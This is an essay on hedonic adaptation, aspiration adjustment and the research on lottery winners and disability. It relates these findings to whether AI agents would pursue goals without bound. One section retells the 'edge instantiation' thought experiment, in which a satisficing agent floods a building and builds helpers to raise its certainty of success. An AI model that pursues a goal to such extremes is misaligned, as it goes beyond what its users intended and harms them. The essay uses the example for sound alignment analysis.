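# Hedonic adaptation and shifting aspirations: do they limit what people and AI systems pursue?

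## Unbounded pursuit and the processes that might stop it

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a feeling, good or bad, while the circumstance that caused it stays the same. Someone who moves into a larger flat enjoys the space for a few months and then hardly notices it. Aspirations also shift, and people who reach a target often set a higher one. Psychologists and economists have studied both processes since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly to find out whether getting richer makes people happier. In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, both are relevant to the question of what keeps an agent from pursuing a goal without limit.

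People learn many of their values, and few people push any one of them to an extreme. Economists and philosophers often assume that only practical obstacles hold them back. In 2018 Matthew Hornsey and colleagues tested this "maximization principle" in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, asking people in several dozen countries how much of various good things they would choose to have. The average ideal for personal goods such as health, freedom and happiness was about 70 to 80 out of 100, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. The questions on intelligence and lifespan had no upper limit, so a reluctance to choose the top of a scale could not have lowered those answers. The median respondent wanted an IQ of about 130 and, given a pill for eternal youth, 120 years of life.

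Some alignment researchers treat this moderation as evidence about machines. Training shapes an AI system through feedback, somewhat as experience shapes a child, so if human learning ordinarily produces values that stop short of extremes, machine learning might as well. Others reply that the brain is a collection of makeshift solutions produced by evolution, and that little about it need carry over to machines. Much of the restraint may also come from outside the person. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe AI systems as free of the social norms and institutions that constrain people. How useful the human case is as evidence about AI therefore depends on why people stop, which could be because their goals recalibrate as they go or just because they get tired.

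### Maximizing, satisficing and a pot of water

Maximization means choosing the option that scores highest, however extreme it is. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means taking an option that meets the aspiration level (the result that counts as good enough) and searching no further. For example, a person asked to fill a pot that holds four buckets of water pours in four buckets and moves on to something else.

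*Edge instantiation*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes a capable artificial agent with a similar task, filling the cauldron from the sorcerer's apprentice story. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the building. Edge instantiation is the tendency of strong optimization to satisfy a stated goal in an extreme way that the goal's author did not intend. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the explanation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive unmentioned features to extreme values. For instance, an agent that maximizes the number of smiling faces will make each face as small as it can.

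Neither of the article's two versions of satisficing, or settling for a good-enough result, reliably prevents unbounded pursuit. In the first, the agent scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. After pouring four buckets, it is 99.9% sure of success. Building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron would raise that to 99.99%, so the agent builds them, because it still maximizes its expected score. In the second, the agent accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Pouring four buckets now qualifies, but so does a plan that causes a flood. If any stage of the agent's planning ranks plans by another measure, such as how little disk space they use, the agent may choose the one that causes a flood.

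These thought experiments are about an agent that plans by scoring options, and trained systems may or may not work that way. They do show that a threshold alone doesn't explain the behavior of the person with the pot. She also cares about the floor, and she probably never considered flooding the kitchen.

### Five processes and one salary

People have several reasons to pursue less, and writers often conflate them. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, for example, describes the hedonic treadmill (the claim that because people adapt, better circumstances bring no lasting gain in happiness) as both adaptation and rising desires. These processes differ in what a person does next.

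Suppose Ana, a bookkeeper, has just had a raise from $50,000 to $100,000 a year. Her aunt offers her another $20,000 a year for nothing, and a second firm offers her $20,000 a year for evening work.

**Diminishing marginal value** means that each further dollar is worth less to her than the one before. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) estimates from six surveys covering more than 50 countries that the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.26% for each 1% rise in income. By that estimate, a dollar is worth about 42% as much to Ana as it was before her raise. Under a simpler logarithmic rule, the dollar's value halves when income doubles. The extra $20,000 would then have been worth ln(70/50), or 0.34, on her old salary, and is worth ln(120/100), or 0.18, on her new one. If avoiding evening work is worth 0.25 to her in the same units, she would have taken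 the job last year but turns it down now, though she still takes her aunt's money.

That is true however rich she gets. If the estimate of 1.26 held at every income, the total value of money would approach a ceiling but never reach it, so someone who ranked options by value alone would always prefer the larger sum. The cauldron agent goes from 99.9% to 99.99% for the same reason.

**The burden of effort** leads to the same two answers for a different reason. If money had kept all its value for Ana but she now found evenings at a desk exhausting, she would refuse the job and accept the gift. If the work were easy enough, with a burden of 0.1 instead of 0.25, she would take the job too, even at the lower value she now puts on money. This kind of limit weakens as effort becomes easier, so it offers little reassurance about an agent that can copy itself or work all night with almost no effort.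 The article on edge instantiation describes a related risk, that an agent can behave normally while it has few options and turn to extreme solutions once it finds more.

**Satiation** is a state in which more of a thing has no further value to the agent, or negative value. Of the five, only satiation gives Ana a reason not to take her aunt's money. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested for it by asking 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". Respondents chose a prize in an imaginary lottery. The prizes rose by factors of ten from $10,000 to $100 billion, all with the same odds. The lottery was meant to keep the effort and risk of earning a fortune from affecting the answers (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). In 86% of the countries, most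 people chose $10 million or less. The share who chose the top prize ranged from 8% to 39% across countries.

That is decent evidence that most people's stated wants have a limit that effort does not explain, and that many other people's have no such limit. But the prizes were imaginary, and $100 billion would also bring fame and bodyguards, so some respondents may have turned it down to avoid those. Each person also chose only once, so the answers don't show whether people who chose $10 million would still think it was enough after living on it for five years.

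If a raise delights Ana in January but means little to her by December, she has undergone some **hedonic adaptation**. That alone doesn't determine what she does next. She may take an evening job to get the January feeling back. She may conclude that the pleasure of a raise doesn't last and take up the cello. Or she may carry on as before, because she never based her working hours on how she felt about her salary. It is also disputed whether people adapt to income at all. Kaiser (2020), in *People do not adapt*, found no evidence in long-running German and British surveys that life satisfaction adapts to income.

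**Aspiration adjustment** changes the target. If Ana was aiming for $90,000 and keeps that target after reaching it, she has no reason to keep looking at job advertisements. If her success moves the target to $130,000, she takes the evening work and keeps looking. Targets can also fall after failure, which ends a search sooner. *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness* (Stutzer, 2003) uses Swiss survey data from the early 1990s and measures the target as the monthly household income that people called "sufficient". That amount rose with people's own income and with the average income of their community. Among people with the same income, those with higher aspirations were less satisfied with life.

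Stutzer attributes the link between people's aspirations and their own income to hedonic adaptation, and this is where adaptation and shifting aspirations are easiest to confuse. Either can happen without the other, since a person can raise her income target while still loving what her last raise bought, or grow bored with it all and never raise the target. Stutzer's average respondent also earned 5,653 Swiss francs a month, more than the 4,422 reported as "sufficient", so the survey question may have measured something more modest than what people were striving for.

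Researchers disagree about whether targets always keep pace with success. The economist Richard Easterlin used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that wants grow as fast as incomes, so the gap stays at about two goods. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) analyzed the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants, and that about a third of the sample had none. Reviewers objected that ten goods cannot cover everything a person might want, as Bain recounts in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*. The objection is reasonable, since someone who has a second car may now want a boat, which was not on the list. But the short list weakens Easterlin's conclusion just as much. In addition, only about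 half of the respondents said they wanted a lot of money.

### Feeling and choosing

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels, and decision utility is the weight the outcome carries in a choice. Adaptation concerns experienced utility, while unbounded pursuit concerns decision utility. An agent pursues something without bound if it still chooses more, however much it has. Inferring one from the other requires a further premise about how feelings influence choices.

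Research on income shows that people's satisfaction and their choices can suggest different limits. Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) drew on 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Both their moment-to-moment feelings and their overall satisfaction with life rose with the logarithm of income, with no plateau above $75,000 a year. His *Money and Happiness* (2024) added two samples of wealthy people, who were happier still. These are associations, so money may not be the cause. Satisfaction has no visible ceiling in these studies, but most people in the lottery study named one when they had to choose, so a person could turn down money that would have made them happier.

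Neuroscientists have also produced the reverse in the laboratory. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, calls the two components "wanting" (a pull towards a reward, often set off by a cue) and "liking" (the pleasure of getting it). Until the late 1980s, he and most of his colleagues thought the two were the same thing and that the brain chemical dopamine was responsible for both. His group measured liking by facial expression, because rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions. They never ate, drank or sought any reward of their own accord, but their faces showed normal liking when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths.

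Cases where wanting grows without liking matter more for the question of limits. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes rats that ate eagerly when their dopamine system was electrically stimulated but showed no extra liking for the food. Among people with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, 15% or more develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping. They do not seem to enjoy these activities any more than before, and the compulsions typically decline when doctors cut the dose. Robinson and Berridge argue that addiction works in a similar way, with repeated drug use strengthening wanting for years while liking stays flat or shrinks. In one experiment they cite, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose too weak to feel, while insisting that both available buttons gave them placebo.

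Meeting a bodily need reduces wanting to some degree. Food tastes better and is more attractive when an animal is hungry, and both effects weaken once it has eaten. But meeting the need does not always stop an animal from eating. Berridge cites dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein and kept eating their usual meals until they were obese.

Rolls doubts that the split between wanting and liking runs deep. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he calls the dissociation "apparent". On his theory, genes specify certain things as rewards, and the same specification makes an animal work for the reward and feel something on receiving it, which is an efficient arrangement for evolution. That would explain why wanting and liking usually occur together, but it is harder to reconcile with the rats that liked sugar and would not work for it.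 Berridge himself identifies a more serious limit on the evidence. His "wanting" is an urge triggered by cues, which he distinguishes from deliberate, goal-directed desire, and Ana presumably relies on the latter when she considers a second job. The experiments show that pursuit can survive without pleasure, but not how often it does so in ordinary ambition.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

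Artificial agents show a version of this split, whether or not they have preferences or feelings. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving feedback. The reward is the number it receives after an action. The policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and the value of a situation is the total reward expected from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the difference between what came and what was predicted, where r is the reward, V(s) is the value predicted beforehand, V(s′) is the value of the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. In common methods that learn from this error, a positive error raises the value estimate and makes the action more likely, and a negative error does the opposite. If the system predicts a reward of 10 from a certain move, receives exactly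 10, and no further reward follows, the error is zero. The system then has nothing left to learn from the move, much as a familiar salary no longer thrills Ana, but its policy still selects that move.

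## How the adaptation level moves

Ana's familiar salary no longer thrills her because she compares it with what she is used to. A person's adaptation level is the level of stimulation or fortune she is used to, and she judges anything new against it. For example, water at 55°F (13°C) feels warmer to a hand that has just been in ice water than to one that has been in hot water. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) point out in *Hedonic Adaptation* that a thermometer, which has no adaptation level, shows the same reading in that water whether it was stored in an oven or an ice bath.

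### From lifted weights to happiness

The American psychologist Harry Helson put this into numbers in the 1940s. He studied perception, including how colors look under tinted light and how heavy a weight seems. In the weight experiments, people lifted a series of small weights and rated each one on a scale from very light to very heavy. If they also lifted a much heavier comparison weight, they rated the same small weights as lighter. Helson defined the adaptation level A as the weight that a person would call neither heavy nor light, and proposed the formula

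A = S^p × B^q × R^r, where p + q + r = 1.

S stands for the focal stimuli, the ones the person is judging. B stands for the background stimuli, such as the comparison weight, and R for the residual stimuli, whatever remains from earlier experience. The exponents give the influence of each. The formula is a weighted geometric mean, which averages ratios instead of differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small weights average 200 grams, the comparison weight is 800 grams, past experience also centers on 200 grams, and the exponents are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The adaptation level is then 283 grams, against 350 for an ordinary weighted average. Adding the comparison weight has raised the level from 200 grams, so a 250-gram weight that used to feel heavy now feels light. Helson used the geometric mean because he assumed that sensation follows the logarithm of physical intensity.

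Researchers soon raised objections to the formula. Sarris found that extreme weights shift people's judgments less than it predicts. The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that some of Helson's results reflected only how people used words. Someone who calls a weight "very heavy" among light ones and "very light" among heavy ones may feel the same pull on her arm both times. Stevens accepted that the color experiments showed real adaptation. His doubt about the weight experiments applies equally to surveys in which people rate their own happiness.

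The psychologists Brickman and Campbell (1971) applied the theory to happiness in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* and named the hedonic treadmill. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) summarizes their view that people react briefly to good and bad events, then return to neutral, and keep striving because they wrongly believe that the next achievement or relationship will make them happier. That mistaken belief is a separate assumption from the return to neutral, since feelings could fade just as fast in someone who knew that they would.

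In the 1978 study of lottery winners, Brickman and two colleagues described two mechanisms behind the hedonic treadmill. **Contrast** means a peak experience makes ordinary pleasures seem dull by comparison, so a winner may enjoy breakfast less. **Habituation** means the new pleasures wear off, so the winner gets used to the new car. Contrast can start at once and affects things that have not changed, while habituation takes time.

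### A simple updating rule

Helson's average takes no account of time. A fancy dinner last year counts as much as one last week. A common rule in later models corrects this by moving the adaptation level part of the way towards the latest experience:

A(t+1) = A(t) + k[x(t) − A(t)]

Here x is the actual level of something, such as income, and k, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adaptation. The felt change is h(t) = x(t) − A(t), and zero is neutral. If k is 0, the adaptation level never moves. If k is 1, only the change in x since the previous period matters.

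Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the rule with a week of something pleasant, such as hours of sunshine or encyclopedias sold, and k = 0.5. A person who is used to 3 gets 3, 5, 12, 4, 5, 5 and 5 from Monday to Sunday. Tuesday's 5 feels like +2. Friday's 5 feels like −1 because Wednesday's 12 has raised the standard, an effect called contrast. By Sunday the same 5 feels like −0.25, as the person gets used to it again.

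The following table applies the rule to income, again with k = 0.5. The numbers are made up for illustration. Income has been 100 for a long time and then jumps to 200.

| Periods since the jump | Felt change h if income stays at 200 | Income needed to keep h at 100 | Income needed in the logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 50 | 250 | 283 |
| 2 | 25 | 300 | 400 |
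| 3 | 12.5 | 350 | 566 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 700 | 6,400 |

If income stays at 200, the feeling halves every period. To keep it at 100, income has to rise by 50 every period to match the rise in the adaptation level, which is k times h. A person who adapts more quickly needs faster income growth to keep the same feeling.

In the logarithmic version, which is closer to Helson's, the feeling depends on the ratio of income to the adaptation level. To stay at twice the adaptation level, income must grow by a constant factor each period, here the square root of 2, an increase of about 41%. The two versions require similar incomes at first, but the logarithmic one requires far more after ten periods. Killingsworth's finding that well-being rises with the logarithm of income makes this version somewhat more plausible, although he compared people at different incomes and did not track how anyone's feelings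 faded.

Under the linear rule, each period's feeling equals that period's rise in the adaptation level divided by k, so the feelings over any stretch of time add up to the total rise divided by k. With k at 0.5, a person whose income goes from 100 to 200 has had 200 units of feeling in total once she has fully adapted, whether the money came in one jump or ten small steps. Going back to 100 eventually takes all 200 away. If her income has a ceiling, her average feeling must tend towards zero in the long run, however her raises are timed. This arithmetic matches Brickman and Campbell's gloomy conclusion. The result is worse if people adapt faster to gains than to losses, as Strahilevitz and Loewenstein have proposed. With k at 0.5 for gains and 0.25 for losses, the same round trip brings 200 units of pleasure and 400 of disappointment.

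Suppose Ana wants every January to feel like the month after her big raise. Because the feeling fades as she gets used to each salary, she needs a new raise every year and can never stop at any salary. The fading doesn't change how much someone works if she never chose her hours by that feeling, or if she wants as much money as possible and would have kept earning anyway. The moving baseline creates endless pursuit only in a person who is after the feeling, and even she might choose differently if she foresaw that it would fade.

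### Memory and expectation

Real baselines don't follow the rule exactly. Some experiences keep their influence for decades. Parducci, a psychologist who studied how context affects judgment, read the memoirs of Russians who lost their fortunes when they fled the 1917 revolution. These Russians seem to have felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing their circumstances with their former wealth. Other experiences have almost no influence, even when they are recent. A Christmas bonus probably doesn't make January's ordinary salary disappointing, because people don't regard the two as comparable.

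A person may also have several baselines at once. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a woman who earned $20,000 for six years, then $50,000 for two, and now earns $40,000. She might compare her pay with a single figure in between, but they think it more likely that she sometimes compares it with $20,000 and sometimes with $50,000. If so, the same pay can please her at some times and annoy her at others, even if her circumstances don't change.

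Expectations affect the adaptation level as well as memories. Siegel and his colleagues gave rats slowly increasing doses of heroin until they could survive amounts that would have killed them at the start. The rats usually survived these doses when injected at the usual time and place, but the same dose in a new setting was often fatal. Their bodies had adapted to cues that predicted the drug as well as to the drug itself. Something similar may happen to prisoners, who often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating, perhaps because they are already comparing their cell with freedom.

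The economist Bernard van Praag estimated how much past, present and future income affect the baseline people use to judge an income. He asked people which incomes they would call "insufficient", "sufficient" and so on, and took the midpoint between those two answers as the baseline. In British data, this year's income had a weight of 0.75, last year's 0.16 and next year's 0.09. With these weights, the baseline would catch up with most of a raise within the year it arrives. But this baseline may reflect the income people aspire to instead of the one they are used to, so the weights are weak evidence of how quickly the pleasure of a raise fades. Van Praag also thought his method underestimated the weight of the future.

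### Set points and ranges

Set-point theory, which is closely related to the treadmill, holds that each person has a stable, partly inherited level of happiness to which they return after good and bad events. Unlike an adaptation level, which is a level of circumstances, a set point is a level of feeling. Once Ana is used to her raise, her adaptation level has doubled but her set point has not changed.

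A set point adds a constant to the formula, so that h = c + (x − A), with a different c for each person. The original treadmill sets c to zero, which seems wrong. Diener and colleagues report that in about three quarters of the samples in one review, people had more pleasant than unpleasant feelings, and that 80% of respondents in a worldwide survey called themselves very or quite happy. In a study they cite, identical twins raised apart resembled each other in well-being much more than fraternal twins raised apart, which suggests that c is partly inherited. They also doubt that one constant per person is enough. In an eight-year Australian survey, changes in people's satisfaction with work and with marriage correlated at only 0.48. The most disputed part of the theory is its strictest form, in which no circumstance has a lasting effect on happiness, and Diener and colleagues reject it.

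Frederick and Loewenstein suggest a similar constant for activities, because even an average pizza is pleasant, while an exam grade pleases or disappoints mainly by comparison.

If the constant is positive, a person's normal state is mildly cheerful, so she can feel fine on a flat income and needs income growth only if she wants to feel better than usual. But she won't necessarily pursue less. Diener and colleagues describe research in which good moods make people more inclined to approach new goals, so contentment may even encourage ambition.

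Parducci's range-frequency theory drops the idea of an average baseline altogether. A person judges an outcome by its position between the worst and best outcomes she has in mind, and by its rank among them. For example, a traveling salesman earns $0, $95, $100, $100 and $90 on his first five days. The $90 is close to the top of the range, which makes it look good, but it is the second-worst day of the five, which makes it look bad. On scales from 0 to 1 it scores 0.9 for range and 0.25 for rank. If he gives both equal weight, the result is 0.575, slightly better than neutral. (Helson's geometric mean has trouble here, because a single day of zero earnings makes the whole average zero.)

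The five days average about 0.64 on this measure, and would again next week if he earned the same amounts. Under the updating rule, his average feeling would instead drift towards zero. In *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), Parducci proposed that happiness is a negatively skewed distribution, meaning that most experiences lie near the top of a person's range and a few lie far below. On this theory, a salesman can stay satisfied without ever earning more, as long as an occasional bad day keeps the bottom of the range in his mind. A spectacular day does harm because it raises the top of the range. If he once earns $1,000, the range score of an ordinary $100 falls from 1 to 0.1.

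### Two ways for a feeling to fade

When a feeling fades, the baseline may have moved or the person may have become less sensitive in general. Frederick and Loewenstein call the second process desensitization, and illustrate the difference with a new prisoner. At first he is miserable in his seven-foot cell, and a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better. Once his baseline has shifted to seven feet, he is less unhappy and cares much more about the two extra feet.

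This happens because feelings respond strongly to changes near the baseline and weakly to changes far from it. Suppose the strength of a feeling is the square root of the distance from the baseline, and the man was used to a room 32 feet long. On his first day, the seven-foot cell feels like −5 and the nine-foot cell like −4.8, a difference of 0.2. After he has adapted, they feel like 0 and +1.4, so getting the larger cell is worth about seven times as much effort to him as on the first day. If he had instead become half as sensitive to everything, the difference would have shrunk to 0.1.

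Desensitized people, whom Frederick and Loewenstein describe as "hardened" or "jaded", typically have little motivation to change anything. A shifted baseline can instead increase motivation. A graduate student living on $10,000 a year may not bother to negotiate between starting salaries of $60,000 and $65,000. A few years later, used to earning $60,000, she may leave her friends and move to another city for the extra $5,000.

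If someone says only that a raise no longer excites her, either process could be responsible. Her reaction to the next offer would be more informative. A shifted baseline may also redirect effort instead of increasing it. In Frederick and Loewenstein's example, a prisoner stops longing for freedom and starts campaigning for a bigger cell. They suggest that a person probably can't change a bad situation that persists, so getting used to it saves energy for things she can change.

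Feelings can also grow with repetition, which psychologists call sensitization. A disliked roommate, for example, becomes harder to bear each month. Pleasures can grow too. When Crandall offered doughnuts to workers at a remote Alaskan fish cannery on 13 occasions over 29 days, they ate more as time went on. This suggests that they came to like the doughnuts more, although eating more is not direct evidence of greater pleasure, as Berridge's experiments with rats showed. If pleasure grows with exposure, a person can want more and more of something even if their baseline doesn't rise. Connoisseurs may experience both growing pleasure and a rising baseline. Frederick and Loewenstein suspect that training the palate increases the pleasure of small differences in wine, but also makes more bottles disappointing.

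### Kahneman's two treadmills

Around the end of the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that part of what looks like adaptation might be a change in standards. On the hedonic treadmill, pleasure fades, whereas on what he called the satisfaction or aspiration treadmill, it lasts but people come to expect more of it, so they rate their lives the same as before. Kahneman (2008) recalls in *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill* that the idea came from his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, who was convinced that people are happier in California. Surveys showed that Californians were no more satisfied with their lives than other Americans. Treisman answered that Californians do enjoy life more, but have become used to it and set a higher standard.

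If this idea is right, good circumstances should affect people's feelings during the day more than their overall judgment of their lives. Kahneman's team tested this by asking women to reconstruct the previous day episode by episode and rate how they had felt in each. Kahneman and Riis describe the results for 1,018 working women in Texas in *Living, and thinking about it*. Income correlated 0.05 with enjoyment over the day and 0.20 with life satisfaction, the reverse of what the idea predicts. Teachers at good and bad schools likewise differed more in job satisfaction than in how they felt while working. The team had been so sure of its hypothesis that it first misread the teachers' data as support.

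A single day is a noisy measure of how someone usually feels, and this noise could lower the first correlation. But Kahneman writes that the team could rule out a statistical artifact. He suggests that money improves some hours and worsens others. Women with high incomes had more enjoyable activities, but also spent more time on work they did not enjoy. He gave up the aspiration treadmill hypothesis, though he still found it attractive.

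He gave up the idea that rising standards keep a lasting gain in pleasure from showing up in survey answers. The study compared women with different incomes and did not follow anyone through a raise, so it doesn't show whether people aim higher after a success.

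## Lottery winners, paralysis and how far people adapt

The study that made hedonic adaptation famous didn't follow anyone through a change either. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, interviewed 22 people who won at least $50,000 in the Illinois State Lottery, 22 controls from the same areas, and 29 people paralyzed in accidents between a month and a year earlier. The paralyzed group were patients at a rehabilitation institute, 11 paraplegic and 18 quadriplegic, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*. Everyone rated their present happiness from 0 to 5, and how much pleasure they took in everyday events such as eating breakfast.

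| Group | Present happiness | Pleasure in everyday events |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Paralyzed accident victims | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The winners were slightly happier than the controls, but the difference of 0.18 could easily be chance in groups this small. They took significantly less pleasure in everyday events, as the contrast mechanism predicts. In a second study, the same team found that winners' lower pleasure wasn't because lottery ticket buyers differ from other people, or because the interview had reminded winners of their prize.

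The paralyzed patients enjoyed everyday events no more than the controls did, although contrast ought to work in the other direction too and make small pleasures seem better after a catastrophe. They compared the present with an idealized past instead, which did not make them any happier.

### How the story changed in the telling

The accident victims in the study scored more than a full point below the lottery winners on overall happiness. Yet people often retell the study as proof that winning the lottery and losing the use of one's legs eventually make no difference to happiness. The psychologist Ed Diener's influential 1984 review described quadriplegics as no less happy than anyone else. A page of sermon material, Preaching Today's *Accident Victims Happier Than Lottery Winners*, makes an even stronger claim in its title, but the victims scored higher only on everyday pleasures, and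 the difference was small.

The paralyzed patients also scored significantly below the controls. Two decades after his review, Diener and two coauthors went back to the 1978 data and put the gap at about 0.75 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ, and psychologists usually call a gap of 0.75 large.) Readers in 1978 were probably surprised that the patients' average was above the midpoint of the scale. But as Diener and colleagues point out, that shows only that disabled people are less miserable than outsiders expect. To find out whether someone has adapted, researchers need to compare her with people who never had such an accident, and ideally with herself before it.

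The 1978 team did not measure happiness before the lottery wins or accidents. It also found no effect of the time since the event, although adaptation should produce one. This was a weak test, because there were 29 patients, all within a year of their accidents. In addition, 48% of the winners the team approached did not take part, compared with 15% of the accident victims, and it is unknown how happy those winners were.

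The sample was also too small to show that winning makes no difference. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, converted the 1978 result into an effect of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000 of prize money, with a standard error of 0.025. The average prize was $1.18 million in 2011 dollars, which implies that winners gained about 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.74. So the data are compatible with winning having no effect on happiness, lowering it somewhat, or raising it by about as much as paralysis lowered it.

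Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, a 2026 book chapter by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, rightly criticizes the small samples and the single interview, but wrongly describes the winnings as modest. They averaged more than a million dollars, far more than the prizes in most later lottery studies.

### Swedish winners, up to 22 years later

Lindqvist and colleagues had much better data. In 2016 Sweden's statistics agency sent a survey to people who had played one of three lotteries between 1994 and 2011, and 3,362 of them (69%) answered. Together they had won $277 million after tax. The letter did not mention lotteries, so that winners wouldn't answer with their prize in mind.

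The comparisons are close to a true experiment. In one lottery, the researchers matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets that month but did not win a large prize. In the other two, people won a place on a television show through a scratch card, and a draw on the show decided how much they got. The researchers compared people who drew different amounts from the same set of prizes. They published their analysis plan before seeing any answers, which kept them from trying different methods until one gave an interesting result.

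Each $100,000 in lottery winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations and satisfaction with personal finances by 0.067. The effects on happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were not clearly different from zero.

Converted to yearly income, the prizes raised life satisfaction about as much as one would expect from comparing richer and poorer Swedes. A $100,000 prize raised it by only 0.07 points on the survey's scale from 0 to 10, which Lindqvist and colleagues compare to cutting a daily commute by 25 to 40 minutes, but spread over 20 years, that prize is only about $6,000 a year. By this estimate, doubling a household's income would raise life satisfaction by about half a point out of 10, and happiness by about 0.2. That is a rough guide to what Ana could expect from her raise, although she has to work for hers and few of the Swedish prizes were large enough to double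 anyone's income.

The effect on life satisfaction showed no sign of fading between 5 and 22 years after the win. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, if anything larger than in the full sample. This is hard to reconcile with the simple updating rule for the adaptation level. If the level closed half the gap every year, only 3% of the initial gain would remain after five years and almost nothing after eleven. To leave an effect of 0.037 after five years, the initial gain would have to be well over one standard deviation per $100,000.

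Winners may still have adapted partially or more slowly. The survey included nobody who had won within the previous five years, so winners may have been far happier in the first months and then settled at a smaller gain. The year in which people won was also not random, so earlier winners may differ from later ones. The effect on one of the four measures, satisfaction with finances, did weaken with time. Winners may have raised their financial standards, or they may have had less money left, since earlier research on the same lotteries found that winners spend their prizes slowly over more than a decade. But the effect did not disappear, as it would have if their standards had fully caught up with their wealth.

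Earlier lottery studies mostly find an effect in the same direction, but their estimates of its size are much less reliable. Gardner and Oswald, in *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, followed Britons who had won between £1,000 and £120,000 and found that their psychological health was 1.4 points better on a standard questionnaire two years later. Per $100,000 won, that is more than 200 times the Swedish effect on mental health. The likely reason is that the study had only 137 winners, who won about $9,000 on average. In a study that small, only a huge estimate can pass the usual test of statistical significance, so any result that passes is probably exaggerated. Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that even if the true short-run effect were twenty times their own long-run one, the British study would have had a 6% chance of detecting it.

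A larger German study, Oswald and Winkelmann's *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, also found gains, with winners becoming more satisfied with their income. Newser's *winning the lottery is no curse* reports that they were also more satisfied with life overall, especially after big wins, and gives the sample as 342 people who had won at least $2,770. These results and Kaiser's finding that satisfaction doesn't adapt to income make it look unlikely that satisfaction adapts completely to money.

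### A house that stopped mattering

Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) found a different result in an experiment with very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay who lived in shacks of cardboard and tin. Some of the families, chosen at random, received a prefabricated house. According to the Replication Index chapter, these families became much more satisfied with their housing and remained so. They also became more satisfied with their quality of life, but that gain had disappeared completely within about 28 months.

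Rising ideals about housing don't explain this, because they would have made the families less satisfied with their houses. Schimmack suggests that when people judge their lives as a whole, they think of their relationships, work and health, and think of their housing only if someone asks about it. He and a colleague had found a similar pattern among Germans who moved house. Up to five years later, they were still happier with their housing but rated their lives about the same as before.

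If he is right, the families still valued the house but had stopped thinking about it. That kind of adaptation gives a family no reason to want a bigger house, whereas rising ideals would give it one, even if the family reported the same quality of life in either case.

### Two answers from the same disability surveys

The best evidence on losses comes from panel surveys, which interview the same people every year, including some who later become disabled. In a 2007 study, the psychologist Richard Lucas followed 679 people in a German panel for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in a British panel for somewhat shorter periods. Their well-being fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations and then hardly recovered.

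Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used the same two surveys and found substantial recovery. They studied people who said they were too disabled to work, and classed them as "severely disabled" if they could not do at least one everyday activity, such as climbing stairs or dressing themselves, and "moderately disabled" otherwise. In the simplest comparison, 61 Britons rated their lives at an average of about 4.8 out of 7 in the two years before they became disabled. The average fell to 3.7 in the year they became disabled and rose to 4.1 two years later, a recovery of just over a third of the loss.

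The main analysis fits this equation to the answers:

Life satisfaction = α₀ + α₁D + α₂P + α₃(D × P) + other influences

D is 1 if the person is disabled now and 0 otherwise. P is the share of the previous three years in which she was disabled. When disability begins, P is 0 and the effect is α₁. After three years, P is 1 and the effect is α₁ + α₂ + α₃. If people adapt, α₁ + α₂ + α₃ should be closer to zero than α₁.

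| Severity and method | Effect at first, in points | Effect after three years | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, fixed effects | −0.41 | −0.20 | About 50% |
| Severe, fixed effects | −0.60 | −0.41 | About 30% |
| Moderate, random effects | −0.63 | −0.77 | None |
| Severe, random effects | −0.96 | −1.06 | None |

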